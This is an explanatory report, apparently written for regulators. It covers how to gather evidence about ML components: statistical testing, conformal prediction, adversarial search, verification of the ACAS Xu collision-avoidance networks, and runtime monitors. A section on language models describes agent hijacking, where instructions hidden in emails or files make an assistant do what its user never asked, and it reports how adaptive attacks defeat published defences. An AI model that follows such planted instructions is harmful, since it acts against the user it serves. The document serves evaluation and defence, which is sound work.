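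Ladkin and Littlewood require the future distribution of inputs to be identical to the tested one, "not merely similar". They describe software that enters a maintenance mode after a particular combination of inputs. If that combination never occurs in the old logs but sometimes occurs in the new application, the software will fail there despite a perfect record. An unnoticed feature of the surroundings can have the same effect. One developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working as intended when they switched on a GPS jammer.

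Images that the firm found by searching for failures do not count towards n, because nobody knows how often they would occur in use.

### Labels, model versions and reused test sets

The formula works only if the testers notice every real failure. Suppose the reference labels come from radiologists who overlook the same faint signs as the sorter. If this hides half of the sorter's failures, the observed failure rate is half the true rate, and 2,995 apparent passes support only a bound of 1 in 500. Conversely, if half a percent of the labels are wrong, a perfect sorter will appear to fail about 15 times in 3,000 tests.

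The model must stay the same throughout the test. If the sorter fails on image 2,000 and the firm retrains it, the firm has to start the count again, preferably with new images. Retraining can change the sorter's response to every image, so the new version may fail on some of the 1,999 images that the old one passed.

Testing the repaired sorter on the old images would show only that it now handles images the firm already knows about. A milder form of the same problem arises when a firm tests several candidates and keeps the best. One sorter with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing 2,995 tests. Among 20 such sorters that fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Dividing the permitted 5% by 20, as with α for many certificates, corrects for this and doubles the requirement to about 5,990 passes. A regulator therefore needs to know how many models the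 firm tried, including the ones it discarded. Cima and colleagues permit evaluating several models on one test set, but only under careful control.

### Sampling by situation

A firm can make its estimate less dependent on one hospital's mix of inputs by deciding in advance how many of each kind to test. In the portable-machine example, it could test 1,498 portable images and 1,497 others. If all pass, it can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.2% in both groups. The overall rate is then below about 0.2% at any hospital, whatever its mix of the two. This bound is twice the earlier one for hospital A, but it also covers hospital B, where a failure rate of 3% was previously possible.

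This method, stratified sampling, requires the firm to divide the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work. *CUBICS* (2026) divides it by factors such as weather and lighting, and keeps a performance estimate, with its uncertainty, for each situation. These estimates can also include data from later use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that tests must match the domain's statistical proportions as well as cover all its parts. Splitting the tests evenly between situations breaks those proportions, but the firm can restore them afterwards by weighting each situation's result.

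The number of groups grows quickly with the number of factors. Five factors with four levels each make 1,024 combinations, so 3,000 tests leave about three per combination, and three passes support only the claim that the failure rate is below 63%. Larger groups get more tests but may mix easy and difficult inputs. *More Agents, More Reliable?* recommends forming groups from features that predict difficulty.

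The weights are also uncertain. They can be estimated from deployment logs, but *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* warns that rare tasks leave few records and that users give feedback selectively. A new product has no logs. Supervised use in a sandbox can provide the first ones, but a few months in one hospital may miss a winter flu season.

### Rare events and local robustness

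Some dangerous conditions are too rare for ordinary sampling. Suppose strongly tilted X-rays make up 1 in 1,000 images and the sorter fails on 1% of them. These failures occur once in 100,000 images. A firm can simulate 10,000 X-rays and tilt half of them, so that it sees about 50 failures. Tilted images are now 500 times as common as in real use, so each failure counts as only 1/500:

(50 / 500) / 10,000 = 0.00001

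This correction, called importance sampling, recovers the true rate of 1 in 100,000 from a tenth as many images. But it is much less useful for excluding failures that the firm did not know to look for. The 5,000 untilted images all passed, but by the zero-failure formula the failure rate among such images could still be as high as 0.06%, 60 times the estimate. The estimate also depends on the accuracy of the simulator and of the assumed frequency of 1 in 1,000.

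Local robustness can add information about the images between the test points. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, divide the input space into small cells, estimate how often the classifier gives a wrong answer within each cell, and weight the cells by the operational profile. If three cells account for 70%, 25% and 5% of use, and the classifier errs on 0.01%, 0.1% and 2% of the inputs in them, the overall error rate is

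0.7 × 0.0001 + 0.25 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00132

More than three quarters of this comes from the least used cell, so further work would help most there. The method also yields a confidence level. Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the method on simplified cases. Full-size X-rays are harder because almost every possible cell will have no data, so the firm has to estimate how often patients' images fall into cells it has never sampled.

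### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction controls errors during use by letting the product give more than one answer. The firm first collects, say, 999 labelled X-rays that were not used in training. For each, it records an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the network gave the correct label. It takes the 990th smallest score as a threshold. For a new X-ray, the product outputs every label whose error score would not exceed the threshold.

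If the threshold is 0.85, the product includes any label with a probability of at least 0.15. If the network's output gives an X-ray a 95% probability of being urgent, the X-ray gets only the label "urgent". If the probability is 30%, it gets both labels, and a radiologist can look at it first.

The set contains the correct label with a probability of at least 99% if the order of the images carries no information. In that case, the new image's true error score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 when ranked together with the 999 old scores, and at 990 of those ranks it does not exceed the threshold. For n calibration images and an error probability α, the threshold is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

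The condition that order carries no information is called exchangeability. It holds for independent samples from one unchanging source, and fails when the hospital buys a new machine or starts to treat different patients. The proof assumes nothing about the network, so the network's probabilities need not be accurate. This is useful because, as Cima and colleagues note, the confidence of modern networks often does not match their share of correct answers. A poor network gives two labels more often. A product that always gives both labels is never wrong, so the exit report has to include how often the product gives a single label.

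The 99% is also an average, both over patients and over the calibration sets that the firm might have collected. For any one set of 999 images, the long-run figure will usually lie between about 98.3% and 99.5%. The average over patients is more worrying, because if 5% of X-rays are urgent, the product could leave out "urgent" for a fifth of them and still reach 99% overall. The firm can prevent this by calculating a separate threshold from urgent images alone, if it has enough of them.

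### Data coverage and generalisation in aviation

Aviation authorities are trying to turn these premises into requirements. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), existing aviation software standards such as DO-178 do not suffice for AI because data replace written requirements as the starting point of development. Under objectives that EASA (2024) presented at a conference, the applicant must define the parameters of the operational design domain, set quality requirements for the data and verify both. The applicant must also provide "quantifiable generalisation guarantees" and check them on the test set.

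CoDANN II requires the development data and the operational data to be independent samples from the same distribution. Engineers cannot check this directly for images, since even a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 numbers, but they can compare simpler quantities such as altitude, time of day, brightness and contrast. If the test images differ in brightness from the images in flight, the two sets do not match, but they may still differ in some other respect even when their brightness agrees.

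The data must also cover combinations of quantities, so checking each quantity separately is not enough. In a story that Cima and colleagues treat as folklore, a tank detector learned to recognise the time of day because the pictures with tanks and those without were taken at different hours. Avoiding this error requires pictures with and without tanks at each time of day.

A generalisation guarantee has the form

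average error in use < average error on the development data + ε

where the margin ε shrinks as the amount of data grows. EASA commissioned the MLEAP project, in which Airbus Protect and two French partners spent two years testing ways to meet such objectives. They worked on speech recognition for air traffic control, detection of damage to aircraft, and collision avoidance for drones. In the MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP Final Report*, the margins were precise for networks of moderate size and inconclusive for deep ones. The consortium therefore recommends additional evidence, including statistical hypothesis tests, simulation and conformal prediction.

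The MLEAP Consortium's results on data coverage were also mixed. It identified more than fifteen factors that influence whether a data set is complete and representative, but no tool it tested could isolate even some of them, so experts still have to interpret the results. It also questions what a figure such as 95% accuracy means without information on how the errors are distributed. For a deep network like the X-ray sorter's, a fresh test set divided by situation currently offers firmer evidence than a generalisation bound.

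## Searching for failures with adversarial and stress tests

A random sample shows how often the X-ray sorter fails in ordinary use, but it will almost never contain an altered image that makes the sorter drop an urgent mark. A tester can look for such an image, as an attacker would, by treating the search as an optimisation problem in which a computer keeps changing the input to make the output as bad as possible.

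For an image x and the perturbation set around it, the computer looks for

the x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε that makes loss(f(x′)) as large as possible

The loss is a number that grows as the output gets closer to a violation. For the sorter it could be 0.7 minus the score, so any x′ with a loss of zero or more would disprove the property. If the search finds no such x′, the property may be true, or the search may have missed a counterexample. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the same asymmetry between an attacker, who needs only one method that works, and a defender, who has to show that no method can.

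### Ways to search

A tester who has the model's parameters can use projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD computes the gradient of the loss, which shows for each pixel whether raising its value would increase the loss. It then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss, moves the image back into the perturbation set if it has left it, and repeats.

In the small network from the section on proofs, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) with inputs between −1 and 1, whether PGD finds a counterexample to the false property that y is at most 1.9 depends on where it starts. At x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.2, both units are on and y equals 2·x1, so the search raises x1 until y exceeds 1.9. At x1 = −0.5 and x2 = 0, both units are off and small changes to the inputs don't affect y, so the gradient is zero and the search never moves. A quarter of all starting points have this problem,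 so the chance that five random starts all have it is about 1 in 1,000.

Black-box search uses only the model's outputs. It tries a change to the input, keeps it if the loss goes up, and then tries another. This usually takes many more runs of the model than gradient-based search, but it works when a firm will not hand over the model's parameters or when the gradient is useless.

A corruption suite is a fixed list of ordinary disturbances, such as blur, noise, poor contrast and compression, each at several strengths. The tester applies all of them to a labelled test set and measures how far accuracy drops. The tester does not search for the worst case, so a good result is only weak evidence that the model would withstand an attacker. But the suite is repeatable, takes little computation, and includes changes far larger than any small norm ball allows. If the sorter's accuracy falls sharply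 at the third level of blur, the hospital can check whether its own machines ever produce that much blur. A firm can train its model on the disturbances in a published suite, so a regulator might want to add a few that the firm has not seen.

For a component that controls something, the tester can search over whole situations in a simulator. With the warehouse cart, the computer might vary the starting distance, speed, load and floor friction, and record the smallest distance to the wall in each run. A run that comes within 5 cm of the wall is more promising than one that stays 2 m away, so the computer tries similar conditions next. A simulated collision disproves the property for the simulated cart. The firm should then try to reproduce it on the real cart, because the simulated brakes may be worse than the real ones. If they are better, the search can miss real collisions.

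### How a weak search makes a model look robust

Suppose the firm adds a step that rounds every pixel to one of 16 grey levels before the network sees the image. A tiny change to a pixel now usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD finds no harmful images and the measured robustness rises, even though there may be nearly as many harmful images as before. Researchers call this gradient masking.

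A classifier's gradient can also vanish by accident. Multiplying all of its raw scores by 1,000 never changes which label comes first, but it can push that label's probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) examined a published model whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing the model's scores by a constant made the same search much more effective.

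Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- One large step finds more failures than many small ones.
- Black-box search does better than search with the gradient.
- Random sampling finds failures that the gradient search missed.
- A larger ε does not lead to more failures.
- Some images survive even when the search may change them without limit.

The last sign is the easiest for a regulator to check. With unlimited changes, the tester could replace an urgent X-ray with a normal one, so a search that still finds no failure must be faulty. A search can also be faulty without showing any of the five signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, after researchers had started to treat the absence of the signs as proof of a good search.

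### Published defences that fell

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted in 2018. Seven relied on gradient masking. The attacks broke six of those completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and broke the seventh partially. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that other studies broke ten, thirteen and nine defences at a time, and that more than thirty peer-reviewed defences have been broken in total. Nearly all the developers had tested their own defences but hadn't searched hard enough for failures.

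Adversarial training has held up much better. At each training step, the computer searches for altered versions of the training images that the network misclassifies, and trains the network to classify them correctly. A 2018 network trained this way kept 47% accuracy in Athalye and colleagues' tests, and later tests lowered this only to 44%.

Those later tests used AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built to avoid tuning a search by hand. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a third gradient-based search, and a black-box search with 5,000 queries per image. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Accuracy under attack was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and by more than 10% for 13 models. They recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence but do not claim it is the strongest possible test.

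*RobustBench* (2020) turned this into a public leaderboard, which started with more than 120 evaluations. An early version of the table on the RobustBench website shows four proposed defences with accuracies under attack between 0% and 1.35%, compared with 0% for an ordinary undefended network. RobustBench excludes some kinds of model, such as those with zero gradients, because a standard test suite is unreliable on them. It also adds results from outsiders who adapt their attacks to a particular defence. Such tests take a lot of time, and its maintainers consider them impossible to standardise.

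By 2026 the leaderboard was changing little. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 models in its main category, which uses small CIFAR-10 photos and allows each pixel value to change by up to 8/255. The newest model dated from 2024. The best model classified 93.6% of unaltered photos correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack, while the average model scored 87.49% and 53.44%. The best ordinary network classifies 99.5% of unaltered photos correctly, so even the best model on the leaderboard loses almost six percentage points of accuracy in exchange for robustness.

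### Upper and lower bounds on the same benchmark

Accuracy under attack counts the images that a model classifies correctly and for which the search found no counterexample. A better search might find counterexamples for some of these images, so the figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is a lower bound because it counts only images with a proof of robustness (see the section on proofs). *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses accuracy under attack as an upper bound on what a complete verifier could certify.

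Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, measured both bounds on the same networks. They trained a "teacher" by adversarial training, then trained a "student" of the same design to imitate it while keeping the interval bounds tight.

| CIFAR-10 network | Unaltered photos | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, ε = 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
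| Student, ε = 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Teacher, ε = 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Student, ε = 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

*Results from Melis and colleagues.*

At 8/255, the student's true robust accuracy must lie between 35.84% and 36.69%. Only about 85 of 10,000 photos remain undecided, so a regulator would learn little from further attacks. For the teacher, the range is from about zero to 41.99%. The lower figure is rough because Melis and colleagues tried to verify only ten photos, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. If those ten were typical, the certifiable share could still be as high as 26% under the zero-failure formula.

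The teacher's real figure is probably close to 42%, since adversarial training has withstood years of attacks. But that estimate rests on experience, so it doesn't give a regulator a guarantee. The student comes with a guarantee, but it is almost 20 percentage points less accurate on unaltered photos. For a hospital where nobody is likely to tamper with X-rays, the teacher could easily be the safer choice, even though its robustness can't be proven.

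The records for certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are further apart than the two bounds on the student. The highest certified accuracy in Melis and colleagues' comparison at 8/255 is 40.39%, for SortNet, whose design limits how much any change in the input can alter its output. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also reports that networks of this type are ahead in this setting. The record under attack is 75.28%, but for a different model, so the 35-point gap does not measure the uncertainty about either model's robustness. An exit report should therefore give both bounds for the same model, images and ε.

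### Language models

Neither proofs nor smoothing can cover everything a large language model might write, so the main evidence about how it behaves under hostile use comes from people and programs that try to make it misbehave and learn from each attempt.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows how much the choice of test matters. In a hijacking, someone hides instructions in the emails or files an AI assistant reads, so that the assistant does something its user never asked for. CAISI tested an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the strongest attack in an existing public test set succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the tasks to develop new attacks for this model, which succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back. The model is now old,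 but a regulator who had seen only the first figure would have badly underestimated how easily it could be hijacked.

Repeating the attacks also raised their average success rate, from 57% for one attempt to 80% for 25 in another set of five harmful tasks. Some attacks evidently kept failing, because 25 independent attempts with a 57% chance each would almost always include a success. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately, because an unwanted email does far less damage than stolen files.

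Fixed test sets also go out of date. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the fixed attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so every defence added to it looked almost perfect. Attacks adapted to each defence brought the success rate back up in most cases. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) achieved success rates above 90% against most of 12 defences, although most of the 12 had originally been reported to have rates near zero.

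Adapted tests do not always give worse results than fixed ones. A few adapted rates in *AutoDojo* are lower than the fixed rates, so a firm should run both tests and report the higher rate. In *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026), taking the defence into account raised the measured risk for Gemma 3 from 0.53 to 0.85 in the smallest search, while the risk for Qwen 3.8 stayed below 0.05 either way. The two kinds of test may also use different cases. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) ran its fixed attacks on 420 cases but its adapted ones on only 40, selected as vulnerable, because running everything on all cases would have taken too many resources. This selection could explain part of any difference between the two rates.

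With enough effort, somebody will probably find a failure in any current model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each, though some models failed far more often than others. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers have also greatly increased the effort that an attack takes. It is therefore more useful for a sandbox to measure how much effort a failure takes than to check whether anyone can cause one. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) proposes plotting risk against the computing power spent on the search.

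### When "no failure found" carries weight

The sandbox plan should specify what the firm must disclose about a search, starting with its budget. For PGD, the budget is the number of steps, random starts and images. For a language model, it is the number of attempts, the length of each conversation, and the hours skilled people spent. The report must also state what access the testers had, because a search that used only the urgent mark is much weaker than one that used the network's parameters.

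A reader must also know whether the testers understood the defence and adapted their search to it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (2026) is a good example. It reports results only from attacks that took account of the defence, and it names the one defence for which its budget did not allow such attacks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds the exact model version and a check of the judge, the person or program that decides whether an output counts as a failure.

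These details describe the effort put into a search, but not how well it can find failures. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test this by planting failures. For each image, they replace only the network's last layer, training the new one to separate very slightly altered copies of the image from copies at the edge of the perturbation set. The modified network therefore changes its answer somewhere within the set, and a competent search should find where. They also try random guessing to check that the planted failure isn't too easy to find by luck. The searches originally used to evaluate 11 of 13 published defences failed this test.

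Suppose a firm reports that it searched the inputs around each of 400 X-rays and found no lost mark. If the same search found the planted failure for 392 of the 400, a notified body has some reason to believe the result. If it found only 150, the firm should improve the search and run it again. Even a search that finds 98% of planted failures may catch a smaller share of real ones, because planted failures may be easier to find.

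## From a verified component to a safe system

Proofs, certificates, tests and attacks concern the outputs of one component. Whether those outputs lead to an accident also depends on the sensors that supply the inputs and the machine that carries out the commands. The warehouse cart from the section on properties is a simple example.

Suppose the cart's network reads the distance d to the wall once a second and sets the speed until the next reading. A verifier proves that the speed in metres per second is at most 0.9·d for every distance up to 10 metres. The cart then covers at most nine tenths of the remaining distance between readings, so it never touches the wall.

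This conclusion depends on choosing the right property as well as proving it. A limit of 1.1·d might be just as easy to prove, but it would permit a collision. Someone has to derive the limit from the hazard, which is often slow. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues) describes how a requirement passes from a safety engineer to a control engineer and then to a formal methods specialist, each with a different vocabulary, and often has to repeat the cycle several times.

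The distance the network receives also has to be correct. If the sensor reads half a metre too far, the network of a cart 0.4 metres from the wall receives 0.9 metres, and the cart is allowed to drive at 0.81 metres per second and hits the wall. The argument also assumes that the cart reaches a commanded speed at once, but a heavily loaded cart takes time to slow down. If the sensor returns nothing, the proof no longer applies, so the cart needs a brake that works without the network.

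### The collision-avoidance table and its 45 networks

Researchers have examined nearly every step of this argument for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, the system either advises a left or right turn or reports "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. The advised turn can be weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second).

Its designers computed these decisions rather than writing them down as rules. They modelled encounters between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various next situations with known probabilities, and calculated a lookup table with a score for every action in every situation. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, worked with a version that covers 120 million situations. Each one combines the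 distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. With five scores per situation, the table takes more than 2 GB, and the researchers wanted to compress it to less than 120 MB so that it would fit on existing certified hardware.

One large network reproduced the table in 2.4 MB but took fifty times as long to produce an advisory. Julian and colleagues therefore trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine vertical times and five previous advisories, so that the aircraft runs only one at a time. In ten million simulated encounters, the first set of 45 led to a near mid-air collision in about 1.85 of every 10,000, compared with 1.47 for the table. After two changes to the training, the rate fell to 1.45, practically the same as the table's.

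*Reluplex* (2017) then checked ten properties of such networks, each of which had 300 ReLUs:

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores better than a fixed limit | 45 | proved on 41, time ran out on 4 |
| In similar situations, "clear of conflict" is never the worst action | 36 | proved on 1, violated on 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | proved on all |
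| The advice is consistent in one particular region (six properties) | 1 each | 4 proved, 1 violated, time ran out on 1 |

According to *Reluplex*, the 35 violations were acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. That may well be right, but a regulator should be uneasy when a developer decides that a property does not matter after the component has failed it. The single violation in the last row was a genuine error. The network contradicted the table after a "weak left" advisory with large vertical separation, as simulations had also indicated.

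Computing time no longer limits verification here. The first property took about 110 hours in 2017, whereas in the 2026 competition α,β-CROWN settled every collision-avoidance problem within its limit of 116 seconds. The value of the properties is less clear. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) checked the same ten properties on the lookup tables and found that the tables themselves violate some of them. For example, an intruder that is near and approaching from the left should trigger "strong right", but the tables used after a right-turn advisory sometimes give a different advisory.

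*Reluplex* had checked this property on only one network, so Boniol and colleagues may have extended it to situations it was never meant to cover. Two of the other violated properties concern scores, which the team's encoding does not store. Even so, engineers had used these properties as a standard test for nine years, and it was still unclear whether the property or the table should be changed when they disagree.

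### Following the aircraft through time

None of the ten properties is about collisions. Each concerns a single advisory, while a collision results from a series of advisories and the aircraft's motion between them. To check for collisions, an engineer has to analyse the closed loop, in which each output affects the next input. *Safety of NN Controlled Systems* (Claviere, 2020) breaks this loop into sampling the aircraft's state, preparing the inputs, running the network, turning its output into a command, holding that command until the next one, and the aircraft's motion.

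The usual method, reachability analysis, starts with a set of possible states. A tool bounds the commands the network can give for any state in the set. It then calculates every state the machine could reach under those commands by the next decision, and repeats both steps from those states. If no calculated set contains a collision, none can occur within the period covered, provided the equations of motion are accurate.

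The errors of the approximation can grow with each step. Suppose the cart starts 4 to 5 metres from the wall and its network always sets the speed to exactly half the distance. The cart then halves its distance every second. A tool that uses intervals knows only that the speed lies between 2 and 2.5 metres per second, so it has to allow for the nearest cart driving at the highest speed:

| Time | Calculated distance (m) | Real distance (m) |
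|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 to 5 | 4 to 5 |
| 1 s | 1.5 to 3 | 2 to 2.5 |
| 2 s | 0 to 2.25 | 1 to 1.25 |
| 3 s | −1.125 to 2.25 | 0.5 to 0.625 |

After three seconds, the calculated set extends more than a metre past the wall, although the real cart is in no danger of hitting it. The set is too large because intervals ignore the dependence between speed and distance, just as they ignored a dependence in the small network verified by hand earlier. Using more precise shapes or splitting the starting range into thinner slices helps here too.

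Most such analyses also stop after a fixed number of steps. A proof for unlimited time needs a condition that, once true, stays true after every step. The limit of 0.9·d provides one for the cart, because a cart that has not reached the wall cannot reach it in the next second. Control engineers look for barrier functions, which provide such a condition. Fink and colleagues note that finding one for a large network is still a research problem.

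In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) worked backwards from every state in which the two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation left. They calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and kept only the states in which a network would have given the advisory assumed for that second. They repeated this until no states remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the aircraft's state to a grid before running the networks.

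They assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favoured the system. The search still found near-collisions, usually in less than a minute, and replaying them without the rounding confirmed that the original networks fail too.

The failures are of different kinds. In one, the networks command a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way in time. Better advice within that range might not have helped, and Bak and Tran suggest extending the range. In another, an intruder approaches from behind, and the aircraft is already moving out of its path when the networks turn it back into that path. A third may result simply from how angles are represented. A few seconds before the collision, the angle to the intruder changes from −180 to +180 degrees, which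 is the same direction, and the advisory switches from "weak left" to "strong right".

Random simulation finds such cases only occasionally. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million encounters and found about 17 near-collisions per batch when the aircraft flew at the same height, but an average of only 0.07 when the aircraft approached each other vertically as well as horizontally. A failure rate of 17 in 1.5 million might be tolerable for a system that prevents many more collisions than it causes. The results also concern an early prototype, and Bak and Tran did not run the lookup table through the same encounters, so the compression may not have caused every failure.

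They did prove that no near-collision is possible in the version with rounded inputs if the aircraft itself flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second, they found a collision in the original system. The proof applies only to drones flying at around the speed of sound, but it shows how a closed-loop analysis can turn a finding of "unsafe" into a condition on use, which a competent authority could write into an exit report.

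### Keeping the table as a safety net

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) treats the lookup table as the specification, which avoids the question of which properties matter. The design uses a network wherever it provably agrees with the table, and the table everywhere else.

They divide the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring points of the table. For each box, a verifier calculates every advisory the network could give inside it. The network passes if each advisory also appears at one of the corners. If it fails, or the verifier cannot decide, the developers store the table's entries for that box. In flight, a small program checks whether the current situation lies in a stored box. If it does, the program uses the table; otherwise, it runs the network.

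Damour and colleagues tested the design with both aircraft at fixed speeds and no vertical separation, which leaves 304,000 boxes. DeepPoly took about 15 minutes per network, and the complete solvers then needed 48 to 63 hours for the boxes it left undecided. Letting the speeds vary would raise the number of boxes to about 37 million. At the same rate, the complete solvers would need eight months or more on the same equipment to cover only one of the nine vertical times.

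Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, use a less demanding method for two simplified, open-source collision-avoidance systems. They run the network on every point of the system's lookup table and store the points where it is wrong. Their best networks get at least 97% of the points right, and the networks and stored points together are far smaller than the tables, by a factor of almost 1,000 for horizontal advice. This method guarantees agreement with the table at its points but not between them. A developer could extend the guarantee to all inputs by first rounding each one to the nearest point, as the original table lookup does. The component would then have finitely many inputs, so running it on all of them would amount to a proof that it agrees with the original lookup.

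Both designs guarantee that the hybrid behaves like the table, so it also inherits the table's mistakes. Some near-collisions occurred in simulation even with the table itself. Damour and colleagues recognise that agreement with a standardised table may not convince an authority, and they also compare the two systems in simulated encounters.

The system may not need a neural network. Boniol and colleagues stored the table's decisions exactly, as a diagram of yes-or-no questions that merges identical parts. This shrank five tables of 944 MB to about 12 MB in total. They also compared five of the original small networks with the tables, and the networks gave the right advisory for only 57% to 70% of the points that call for a turn. Their tables contain more points than the 2018 version, so the networks may have learned from different data, which would explain part of the mismatch. The diagrams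 do not store scores, so the system cannot weigh several intruders against each other. A sandbox applicant should still expect to be asked whether the job needs a machine-learning component.

### When the input is a picture

An ACAS Xu network receives five numbers, so a range for each one fully describes a set of situations. A camera on the same aircraft would deliver thousands of pixel values. A runway seen from a given position can look different depending on the sun, the season, tyre marks or dirt on the lens, and no formula defines the set of all images that could result. Without that set, a reachability analysis cannot begin, because its first step is to bound the network's commands over the possible inputs.

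One substitute is a learned image model. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues trained a network to generate plausible runway images from an aircraft's position and heading, plus a few numbers that represent all other variation. They connected this generator to the network that steers the aircraft on the ground. The combined network has only a few inputs, so existing tools can analyse the closed loop. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards its centre.

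If the training pictures contained no low sun, the generator may never produce glare, and the proof then does not cover the mornings when the real camera is most likely to fail. Katz and colleagues therefore also measure how much of a set of plausible pictures their generator can reproduce. That measurement is statistical, so the guarantee for the real aircraft can be no stronger than a statistical one. The generator can also produce pictures that no camera would take, and the engineer may then waste time on failures that cannot occur.

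Alternatively, a firm can check the steering and the camera separately. It proves that the cart is safe as long as the camera's distance estimate is never wrong by more than 20 cm, then tests how often the estimate is that accurate. Even if 99.9% of estimates are within the limit, a cart that takes ten pictures a second will produce one outside it every 100 seconds on average. These errors may come in clusters, and a single one may be harmless, but the proof doesn't cover the moments when they occur.

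A small study of automated parking shows how little a formal result may cover. In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues examined a network that had learned to park by trial and error in a simulator, with a success rate of about 96%. The network uses lidar, which measures distances with laser beams, and controls throttle, brake, steering and reverse gear. For three situations close to other cars, they used the verification tool Marabou to check whether the network could give certain dangerous commands, such as strong acceleration with a sharp turn. Without noise, the network passed all six checks.

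Each situation was a single recording from a successful run, and Bellotti and colleagues leave checking ranges of inputs to future work. A check on one fixed input seems to establish no more than running the network once would. When they added random noise to the lidar readings and repeated the checks 1,000 times, some checks failed, one of them in 11% of runs. With heavier noise, the car often stayed where it was, which is reassuring in a car park. The study does not follow the car through time, so it does not show that the car avoids collisions.

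### Monitors and fallback controllers

If a network is too complicated to verify, an engineer can surround it with parts that can be verified. A runtime monitor checks each command before the machine carries it out, and switches control to a simple, verified controller if the command could lead to an unsafe state.

For the cart, the fallback could be the brake. At 2 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 2 metres per second every second, the cart needs 1 metre to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the cart can travel another 0.2 metres before the next check. The monitor must therefore apply the brake whenever less than 1.2 metres remain. The safety argument holds for any network, even one that always commands full speed, so the firm can retrain the network without repeating the proof.

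The argument still relies on the sensor and the physics. On a wet floor that halves the braking force, the cart needs 2 metres to stop and hits the wall. The system also needs a fallback that is safe in every situation where the monitor might trigger it. A cart can stop and a hospital can send an X-ray to a radiologist, but an aircraft cannot stop in flight.

Other monitors are designed to detect inputs unlike the network's training data, such as pictures with glare. They have no stopping distance to calculate, so they use a threshold and will sometimes be wrong. Suppose 1 in 10,000 inputs is dangerous, and the monitor catches 99% of those but also raises an alarm for 1% of harmless inputs. Out of a million inputs, it catches 99 dangerous ones, misses 1, and raises 9,999 false alarms. At ten inputs a second, that is a false alarm about every ten seconds, so the warehouse would probably switch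 the monitor off.

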